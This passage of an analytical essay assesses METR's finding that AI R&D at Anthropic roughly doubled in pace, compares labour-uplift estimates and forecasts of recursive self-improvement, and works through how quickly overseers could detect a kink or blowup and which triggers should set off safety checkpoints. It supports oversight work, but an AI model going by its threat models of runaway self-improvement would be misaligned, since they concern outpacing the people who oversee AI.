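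METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The AECI gave these slope ratios:

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
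| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval allows only for errors in the models' scores. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The low ratios therefore deserve more weight than the interval suggests, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

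METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews gave support for both AI and other causes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

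Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The figure still has some value because it comes from people who saw that evidence and took no payment from Anthropic. But it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view.

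### A jump, a kink or the start of a blowup

In April, a jump and a kink would have produced almost the same score for Mythos. If the AECI rose by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards, roughly METR's main estimate, a model released six months after the break should be about 7 points above the old line. Mythos was 5.8 points above it. By October 2026, new models should be about 14 points above the old line if the change was a kink, but still about 6 points above it if the change was a jump.

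The unreleased models are therefore the best evidence against a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single step at Mythos. The newer internal models don't fit that account, and including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also led METR to consider a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. A second jump soon after Mythos could have had the same effect, but it would need a cause other than faster growth in training compute.

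A jump combined with a steeper slope also fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos matched the data well if the slope also became 1.63 times as steep. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos gave a ratio of 1.69. With these milder slopes, new models would be about 10 or 11 points above the old line by October 2026, only 3 or 4 points lower than a pure kink would predict. The AECI isn't precise enough to detect a difference that small.

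In the mixture, a larger model brings an immediate gain and then helps with research. That mechanism is sensible, but the timing is awkward because training takes months and researchers need time to learn to use a new model well. dprkay accepts that the version without a delay works only if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, before Mythos existed.

The smaller Opus models also appear to be catching up with the larger Mythos class. In dprkay's charts, the Opus models have recently improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos class. That can't continue for long, or the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may be using Mythos to train the Opus models, in which case part of their faster improvement is a delayed effect of the Mythos jump.

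A lasting kink can have causes other than AI doing research. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break in the public ECI was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend didn't break until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, and Anthropic's kink could be the gain from training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, it would be the same kind of break that Epoch AI found across the industry.

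This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It could also explain the ratio of 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's faster pace was already part of the earlier slope. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, since a company can move compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total. The explanation is weaker for October 2026, when METR thought AI was the main cause. Both explanations may be right if reinforcement learning caused the kink and AI labour has since sustained the faster pace.

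The case for a blowup rests more on the feedback loop than on the shape of the curve. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and considers what METR's findings imply for each:

- **Capability to labour.** Each gain on the index seems to add much more research labour than Davidson had thought.
- **Labour to research effort.** This link looks slightly stronger. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck. Compute could still cap research at several times today's pace.
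- **Research effort to capability.** This link looks a little stronger, because some of the acceleration came from progress being easier than expected.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts more weight on METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck for the next year. That finding is hard to assess from outside because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

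The curve is only weak evidence of a blowup. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. A slope that keeps rising would mean super-exponential growth, but that wouldn't establish a blowup, and the error bars are wide enough that a single straight line since late 2025 could also fit. On present evidence, the best description is a kink that includes a jump.

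### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their labour is only one input to progress. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate this speedup, called the labour uplift, and adds an assumption at each step.

| Quantity | Estimated speed-up | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 | METR's central estimate is right, and AI is the cause |
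| Algorithmic progress | 2–3 | Training compute supplies part of progress and kept growing at its old rate |
| Labour needed at the start | 4–9 | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour rose above its trend |
| Labour needed today | About 10 | Faster progress has used up easy ideas sooner |

For the second row, suppose algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress and training compute supplies one third. If algorithmic progress becomes s times as fast, overall progress becomes (2/3)s + 1/3 times as fast, so it doubles when s = 2.5. If algorithms supply only half of progress, it doubles when s = 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

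The third row uses the research effort formula with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights, so research speed is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by a factor of s², which is 4 for s = 2 and 9 for s = 3.

The result of this step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in response to the April system card, uses a weight of 0.55 but describes 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The table shows the labour uplift each weight would require.

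| Algorithmic progress | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0.55 | Weight 0.5 (Cotra) | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 2.5 times as fast | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 times as fast | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9 | 39 |

In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported. Only the bottom right corner of the table comes close to 40-fold. Redwood Research was very sceptical of the estimate and put the requirement at about 5.3-fold. The disagreement matters for METR's conclusion because, if Anthropic's April estimate was right, AI labour can't have caused most of a doubling in October, when even the uplift staff reported was far below 40-fold.

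The last row of Cotra's chain comes from ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress requires faster growth in research effort, but human staff numbers are growing at about the old rate. The uplift from AI must therefore keep rising just to maintain the new slope.

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff report. That agreement is weak support, because the 12 comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions. METR treated it as very loose evidence. In April, when a similar poll gave 4, Redwood Research's best guess for the true uplift was 1.55. If October's 12 was overstated by the same factor, the true uplift would be about 4.7.

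Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides another check. It estimates, using ratings from the company's own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law implies an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. For a tenfold speed-up, the other 74% would have to go 7.4 times as fast. That is possible, because people use AI heavily in work they still lead, but it is a large speed-up to expect from work that still needs a person in charge.

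A lower uplift could be enough if other inputs also grew. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which isn't the same as experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute. If experiment compute grows at the same rate as labour, each only needs to double for algorithmic research to go twice as fast. With Redwood Research's weights, the extra labour alone would then have made research 1.46 times as fast, which is less than half of the gain.

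Tadepalli similarly puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. An acceleration that needs both AI researchers and extra compute is less likely to turn into a blowup, because a company can copy AI researchers more easily than it can keep moving chips into experiments. This holds even if AI caused the extra compute by making it worth buying.

The tenfold figure is therefore best placed in the upper part of a plausible range. With Redwood Research's weights, a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up would require about a 3.7-fold labour uplift, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Even that would be a remarkable change in one year and would mean the first link of the feedback loop is strong.

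### Three forecasts from the same year

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that the current speed-up is the early part of a blowup, or of something very close to one, and that no bottleneck will slow it. It is also subject to every uncertainty in the labour calculation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's doubling and 80% share to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% in the group's most aggressive model. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately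 slow down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

They reached this view partly by comparing several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
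| Rising uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extrapolated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, yet it also gives a date in 2027, so a kink is enough to produce the group's headline forecast. Whether progress follows a kink or a blowup matters more for what happens afterwards, including whether AI that beats top experts at virtually every task arrives before 2028. The forecasters give that a 35–65% chance.

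The February date is the least convincing. It comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, and in most of them AI already matches a typical researcher's judgement in September 2026. If the real cause was something the model leaves out, such as a late gain from reinforcement learning, selecting these runs would give the wrong answer. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the date later. A result with a prior probability under 4% is a reason to doubt the model, but also to check the result.

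Other forecasts had also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. About six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, so the news was less surprising inside the company.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That date is compatible with a kink at Anthropic, since faster progress on well-specified tasks could still leave much other work to automate. Although his forecast is the most sceptical of these, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which would be a blowup or something like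 it.

### What to look for in 2027

The remaining possibilities will take time to tell apart on the index. The table shows how many AECI points Anthropic would gain after October 2026 on five paths. The two blowup curves are logarithmic and start from the same slope as the kink, 29 points a year.

| Path | Gain by April 2027 | Gain by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old slope | 7.5 | 15 |
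| Milder kink (1.63 times the old slope) | 12.5 | 25 |
| Kink continues | 14.5 | 29 |
| Blowup in October 2029 | 15.9 | 35 |
| Blowup in October 2028 | 16.7 | 40 |

A return to the old slope could be visible by spring, but the kink and the blowups would differ by at most about 2 points then, and a new model with a jump like Mythos's would hide the difference. By October the gap would be 6 to 11 points. Comparing models of the same size class would help by removing most of the jump that comes from moving to a larger size. If the Opus models catch up with the Mythos line and then flatten, much of their recent speed came from catching up.

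Future progress at OpenAI and Anthropic could test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning models, so if its slope doubles again in 2027 without a comparable new training method, AI labour becomes the more likely cause at both companies. If Anthropic's slope instead falls as reinforcement learning stops taking a larger share of compute, its kink probably had the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one.

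Data on experiment compute could distinguish a blowup from a kink. Anthropic has proposed publishing the share of its research that AI leads and how it divides its compute. If algorithmic progress keeps accelerating while experiment compute stays on its old trend, the feedback from AI labour is strong. If experiment compute accelerates too, that supports Tadepalli's explanation, and progress should slow when the company can't get more chips for experiments.

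Labour uplift would be the most direct evidence if companies measured it well. A kink lasts only if the uplift keeps growing, and a blowup happens only if it grows fast enough to steepen the slope as well. Emoji polls can't show which is happening. Redwood Research suggests having outsiders survey employees who understand exactly what is being asked, for example how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to get the same results.

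Better figures of this kind will matter more because Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated. METR's 95% interval implies that the AECI has risen by between 23 and 43 points a year since October 2025. That range is wider than the gap that would open over the next year between a continuing kink and a blowup in 2028.

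## How much warning each shape gives

*Warning time* is the time between recognising that progress has changed and reaching a capability that needs new safeguards. It depends on how much notice the overseer gets before the change, how long the change takes to detect, and how much time is left after detection. An overseer who waits until the index clearly separates a kink from a blowup uses up some of that time.

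| Shape | Notice before the change | Delay in detecting it | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Only from the developer's plans | One or two models | None if the jump reaches the dangerous level; otherwise the remaining distance at the old slope |
| Kink | Little | Several months or more | The remaining distance at the new slope |
| Blowup | Doubling times shrink from early on | Two or three doublings | Less after every doubling |

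Suppose a dangerous level lies 30 index points above the best current model. A 30-point jump would reach it as soon as the new model finished training. A jump of 5.8 points, like Mythos's, would cover five months of progress at 14 points a year, leaving 1.7 years before models reached the dangerous level. The curve is straight until the jump happens, so any warning has to come from elsewhere, such as an unusually large order for chips. Ord points out that if each release brings a much bigger gain, society also loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

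### A kink with 30 points to go

At 14 points a year, capability reaches the dangerous level, 30 points away, in 2.1 years. If the slope rises to 29 points a year, about the pace METR found at Anthropic, it gets there in 1.0 year. If the overseer takes half a year to detect the change, capability rises by 14.5 points in that time. The overseer then has about half a year to prepare safeguards before capability rises the remaining 15.5 points, rather than the two years originally planned.

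The remaining time is easy to calculate because the new path is also a straight line. If the overseer's estimate of the new slope has a typical error of 5 points a year, the remaining 15.5 points will take between five and a half and eight months.

### Why detection takes months

The half-year delay comes from the scatter in the scores. Suppose individual models typically land 2 points above or below the trend, partly because of measurement error and partly because some models are better than others. If the overseer fits a line to the models released since the break, the standard error of its slope, meaning the typical size of the error, is

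standard error = σ / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here σ is the scatter, t is each model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date. With six evenly spaced models over half a year, the sum is 0.175 and the standard error is about 4.8 points a year. If the overseer already knows the old slope, an increase of 15 points a year is detectable at three standard errors. With three models over a quarter of a year, the standard error is about 11, so the same increase could easily be chance.

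Smaller kinks take much longer to detect. If models keep arriving at the same rate, a slope increase of 3 points a year (a ratio of about 1.2) reaches three standard errors only after 17 models and 1.6 years. Better measurement helps more than extra models. Halving the scatter shortens the delay by more than a third, while doubling the number of models shortens it by about a fifth.

Half a year is probably optimistic. With a scatter of 2 points, a year of data would be enough to estimate the new slope to within about 4 points a year either way. METR had a year of Anthropic's data, including unreleased models, and its 95% interval still ran from 23 to 43. An interval that wide is closer to what a scatter of 5 points would produce. With that much scatter, an increase of 15 points a year takes a year to reach three standard errors, and the overseer in the example would have about two weeks left.

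Testing the slope again after every release creates another problem, because each test is a new chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call the task of spotting a change as data arrive *sequential change detection*. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. Applied to an AI index, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the old line's prediction from the new model's score.
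2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the scatter, and add the result to a running total.
3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold.

While the old trend holds, subtracting the allowance keeps the total close to zero. If a kink adds 15 points a year to the trend and a new model comes out every tenth of a year, the first four scores should be 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 points above the old line. With a scatter of 2 points, the allowance is 1 point, so the total rises to 0.5, 2.5, 6 and then 11. A threshold of 8 points therefore gives an alarm at the fourth model, less than five months after the kink.

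A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average number of models between false alarms is roughly 2(e^b − b − 1), where b is 1.17 plus the threshold divided by the scatter. The table shows the trade-off at ten models a year. The delays assume that the new scores land exactly on the steeper line.

| Threshold divided by scatter | Average time between false alarms | Delay with a scatter of 2 points | Delay with a scatter of 5 points |
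|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 4 years | 3.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 4 | 34 years | 4.8 months | 8.4 months |

In the last row, the alarm comes a couple of months later but goes decades without a false alarm. In practice false alarms would be more frequent, because one change to a benchmark can shift many scores at once and because the old slope is never known exactly. If the overseer's estimate of the slope is 1.4 points a year too low, scores would drift steadily away from the predicted line and set off the alarm in about two years, even with no change in the pace of progress.

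CUSUM is faster than the slope test because it uses the height of the scores as well as their slope. For the same reason, it can't tell a kink from a jump. A jump of 5.8 points would take the total to 4.8 and then 9.6, which triggers the same alarm at the second model. An overseer could use CUSUM to learn early that the old trend has failed, then the slope test to learn what has replaced it.

### A blowup with three months left

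Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, which puts t* at month 24. The first three doublings finish at months 12, 18 and 21. After each doubling, the time left until t* equals the length of that doubling, so an observer who waits for the third doubling has three months left.

Waiting for the third doubling is reasonable. If a doubling is worth about 5 index points, as it was for METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the ECI, the second doubling raises the slope from 5 to 10 points a year. That increase is about as large as the standard error of a slope estimated from six models. By the time the evidence is convincing, most of the 24 months have passed.

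An observer who mistakes this blowup curve for a kink will greatly overestimate the time left. At month 21, capability is eight times its starting level and has just doubled in three months. If the dangerous level is about 1,000 times the starting level, it is seven doublings away. Those doublings would take 21 months at a steady pace, but they take just under three months on the blowup curve.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than a month, because each one needs a round of training and testing. The first four doublings are unchanged, and every later one takes a month.

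| Capability, relative to the start | Month reached without a floor | Month reached with a one-month floor | Time left after the third doubling, with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 1.5 months |
| 32 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 2.5 months |
| 1,024 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 7.5 months |
| 1,048,576 | 24.0 | 38.5 | 17.5 months |

The floor more than doubles the warning for the thousandfold level but adds none for a dangerous level at 16 times the start. An overseer who relies on a floor needs to know whether the dangerous level is above or below the point where the floor takes effect. Above that point, capability still grows about 4,000-fold a year.

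A milder blowup is harder to see but leaves more time. With a growth exponent of 1.1 and an initial growth rate of 100% a year, the first three doublings take 8.0, 7.5 and 7.0 months. Ordinary scatter in the data could hide that trend. But after the third doubling, the thousandfold level is still about three years away.

Shrinking doubling times can also cause a false alarm. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, which never lead to a blowup. The first two doublings take about 3.7 and 1.5 months. Someone who assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking by the same proportion would predict infinite capability about a month after the second doubling. The next two doublings actually take 1.2 and 1.0 months, and capability reaches 1,000 times its starting level after almost a year. Local data can't confirm a blowup, so an observer has to choose between acting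 on the possibility and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

### Signals that might come earlier

Researchers have tested the capability curve itself more thoroughly on AI than any other warning signal. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a break in the curve in autumn 2024, about 19 months earlier. Detection doesn't have to take that long, since the study analyzed past data and wasn't designed as an alarm. Still, the delay is a reason to look for signals that change before the curve does.

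Labour uplift is a good candidate for an earlier warning sign. If labour has Redwood Research's weight of 0.55 and algorithms supply two thirds of progress, an uplift of 1.5 makes overall progress only about 1.17 times as fast. That would add 2.5 points a year to a slope of 15. The slope test would need 20 models and nearly two years to detect this change, while an accurate measure of uplift could reveal it within weeks.

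A high uplift doesn't by itself mean that progress is accelerating, because uplift has to keep rising just to sustain a faster pace. METR therefore cares less about the size of the uplift than about whether it has started growing faster, according to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of METR's assessment.

METR also separates AI's contribution from other causes. Park describes its made-up example, in which a quantity that used to double every year now grows ninefold, but would have grown threefold without AI. Progress is log 9 / log 2, or about 3.2, times as fast as before, but AI makes it log 9 / log 3, or 2, times as fast as it would otherwise be. An overseer can use the larger number to estimate how soon a dangerous level might arrive, while the smaller one is the better guide to whether a feedback loop is at work. But nobody can observe the growth that would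 have happened without AI, so the smaller number always depends on judgement.

The available measurements of uplift are poor. The average in Anthropic's informal polls tripled between April and October 2026. That rise would be correct if staff overstated their uplift by the same factor both times, but this is doubtful because the models and the ways people used them changed. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people answering similar surveys had been badly calibrated. Redwood Research had to ask what the question in the April poll was and how long people had spent answering it.

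Kwa tries to infer uplift from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, so they would finish twice as many projects and produce twice as much code. If code output more than doubled, that would suggest AI had sped up the other work too. The assumption of fixed proportions is weak because when code takes little effort to write, people may write more of it to test ideas that don't work out. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

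The share of research that AI leads is easier to interpret, because Amdahl's law links it to research speed. The share was 26% in August. If it kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 50% in early 2027 and 90% near the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027. Most of the speedup comes in the last stretch of automation, so tracking the share could give months of notice before the sharpest bend. But nobody has had time to check whether the share predicts later progress.

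Generation time could give warning of a blowup in particular, since a blowup requires it to keep shrinking. Developers plan their training runs, so they can know a generation time before an observer can measure the matching doubling time. Suppose each doubling in the example above is one round. An observer who measures doubling times sees the three-month round when it finishes at month 21, three months before the blowup. A developer knows the planned length when the round starts at month 18, six months before the blowup. No company publishes a regular series of generation times, so this signal remains untested on AI. It could be tested if companies reported them, as Ord proposes.

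Researchers studying ecosystems and the climate look for a different kind of signal. Near a tipping point, a system often recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, because the forces that restore it are weakening. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026) applies a model of tipping points to AI. In its simplest form, the equation is

dX/dt = F − aX + apX²

X is capability, F is outside pressure such as investment, a is the strength of whatever holds AI back, and p is the strength of the feedback. While F is below a/(4p), capability can settle at a stable level. Above that threshold, no stable level exists and capability blows up. A fuller version of the model adds a term that stops the growth at a ceiling.

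In this equation, small disturbances fade at a rate of a√(1 − F/F*), where F is the outside pressure and F* is the threshold. If they fade over about a month when there is no outside pressure, they take two months at 75% of the threshold and ten months at 99%. An overseer could notice that slowing before the tipping point. After the tipping point, the curve would at first show little sign of the coming blowup. If the pressure settled 1% above the threshold, the blowup would come about 31 months later, but capability would rise by only 10% in the first half of that time.

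The equation is an analogy that nobody has fitted to AI data, and it suits AI badly, because AI capability rises every year instead of resting at a stable level. An overseer could instead watch how quickly the growth rate recovers after a disturbance such as a chip shortage. Jones's equation suggests that this wouldn't work either. If AI does all the research and compute grows at a rate c, the growth rate g of algorithmic efficiency follows

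dg/dt = g[λc − (β − λ)g]

When research returns (λ/β) are below 1, g settles at λc/(β − λ), and small disturbances fade at a rate of λc. That rate doesn't depend on how close research returns are to 1, so recovery wouldn't slow down as a blowup became possible. Recovery would also take too long to provide a useful alarm, since disturbances would fade over about ten months with compute growing 3.3-fold a year and no duplicated work.

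### The delay before the public knows

Staff at an AI company can use a new model in their research before anyone outside hears of it, so outsiders who date models by their release see the same curve later.

Suppose that delay is always three months. At 14 points a year, an outsider is 3.5 points behind, and after the kink, about 7. In the kink example, an outsider's warning time falls from about six months to a little over three. In the blowup example, an outsider doesn't see that the third doubling has finished until month 24, which is t*.

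The delay also matters more as generations get shorter. A three-month delay leaves outsiders half a generation behind if each generation takes six months, but three generations behind if each takes one month. Cotra compares a tenfold labour uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. At that rate, they would do two and a half years' work during the delay, though limited compute would keep their models from improving anywhere near ten times as fast.

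The acceleration at Anthropic shows how these delays add up. The table assumes that the AECI rose by 29 points a year from mid-October 2025.

| Date | What outsiders learned | Points gained since the break |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos was above the old trend, and Anthropic credited human research | 14 |
| August 2026 | AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | 24 |
| 5 November 2026 | Progress had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI | 31 |

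If the dangerous level had been 30 points away when the slope changed, Anthropic's models would have reached it shortly before AP (2026) reported METR's finding. Publishing came at the end of the delay and accounted for only a small part of it. According to Park, METR gave Anthropic its full report on 22 October, and the redacted version came out two weeks later.

Disclosure had a larger effect in August. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's risk report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders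 learned of that judgement 16 weeks after the date it referred to, which amounts to about 9 points of progress at the new pace.

Faster publication would not have removed the whole delay, because people inside Anthropic were unsure too. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. An outside evaluator with continuous access would at least see the same evidence as the staff at the same time. METR instead had to request data item by item over eleven weeks, and Park notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it allocated compute. In October, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement under which six METR staff would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

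## What should trigger a checkpoint

A checkpoint needs a trigger, the event or date that makes the safety check due. Most rules use a date, an amount of training compute, a measured capability or a measured rate of progress.

| Trigger | Jump | Kink | Blowup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | One check has to cover the whole jump | Each later check covers more progress | Progress between checks grows without limit |
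| Training compute | Works if a bigger training run caused the jump, but not if a new method did | Late if better algorithms caused the kink | May never fall due |
| Capability | Falls due, perhaps already past the danger level | Falls due sooner, with a larger overshoot | Overshoot grows from test to test |
| Rate of progress | Often a false alarm | Falls due after several models | Falls due, perhaps with little time left |

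### Dates and compute

A date is the simplest trigger because nobody has to measure anything. If an overseer checks the best model every six months, each check covers 7 index points when progress is 14 points a year, and 14.5 points if the slope rises to 29. In the earlier blowup, doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months and so on. If each doubling counts as 5 points, the first three checks cover 2.1, 2.9 and 5 points, so checking every six months would have seemed frequent enough, but the fourth check falls on the day of the blowup. If no doubling can take less than a month, the fourth check covers 17.5 points and each later one covers 30.

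Testing more often can also leave teams less time to improve their tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in its changelog. Under an early version, Anthropic ran comprehensive tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of improvements to already trained models. In October 2024 it changed the three months to six, because teams had been testing so often that they neglected more thorough tests and better methods.

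The fourfold rule was a good idea because it adapts to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the rule triggers a test every 4.3 months. A kink that doubles the slope cuts the interval to 2.1 months, and in a blowup the tests come closer and closer together. But effective compute is hard to measure. If a company assumed that algorithms improve tenfold a year when the true figure was 50-fold, it would test after a sevenfold increase instead of a fourfold one.

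Governments have mostly chosen raw training compute, which is easier to verify. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers plan how much compute a training run will use, so a compute trigger can apply before the model exists.

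These laws use compute mainly to decide which developers have duties, and it suits that purpose. It works poorly as an alarm, because once every leading model is above the threshold, crossing it is no longer a useful warning. A law could add a checkpoint at each further tenfold increase in training compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, those checkpoints would be 17 months apart. If algorithmic efficiency also grows tenfold a year, effective compute would rise about 270-fold between checkpoints. In a blowup driven only by software, training runs wouldn't have to get any bigger, so they wouldn't trigger a checkpoint. Better algorithms also let capable models stay below a fixed threshold. With tenfold efficiency growth, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations a year from now.

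### Capability

A capability trigger is tied more directly to the danger, and it automatically brings the check forward when progress speeds up. For example, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in internal tests.

The main weakness of a threshold is overshoot, because a model could pass it just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. With tests every three months, the overshoot can reach 3.5 points if scores rise 14 points a year and about 7 if they rise 29, plus the full size of any jump.

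Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. According to the ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. Once a model passes every test, the company has to judge for itself how far past the threshold the model is.

It also matters whether a model's release or its first internal use triggers the test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos but which Anthropic didn't plan to release. A rule tied to release would never apply to it. Anthropic's policy does cover such models. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis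 within 30 days.

### Rate of progress

A rate trigger responds to the speed-up itself, so it can require a checkpoint while capability is still far below the danger level. However, it is delayed by several months while enough models come out to measure the new slope. The table summarises the research-automation thresholds of three leading companies. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

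| Company | Automation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI | An AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

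OpenAI's acceleration threshold would trigger a checkpoint very late. If "several months" means three, models would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the company had to act. OpenAI calls this threshold a lagging indicator and a superhuman research agent the leading one.

Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so much depends on its own judgement. But it also sets alert thresholds, meant to show that a model might reach the full level before the next round of tests. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of DeepMind's research levels as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

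### Anthropic's threshold

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its acceleration threshold has two conditions:

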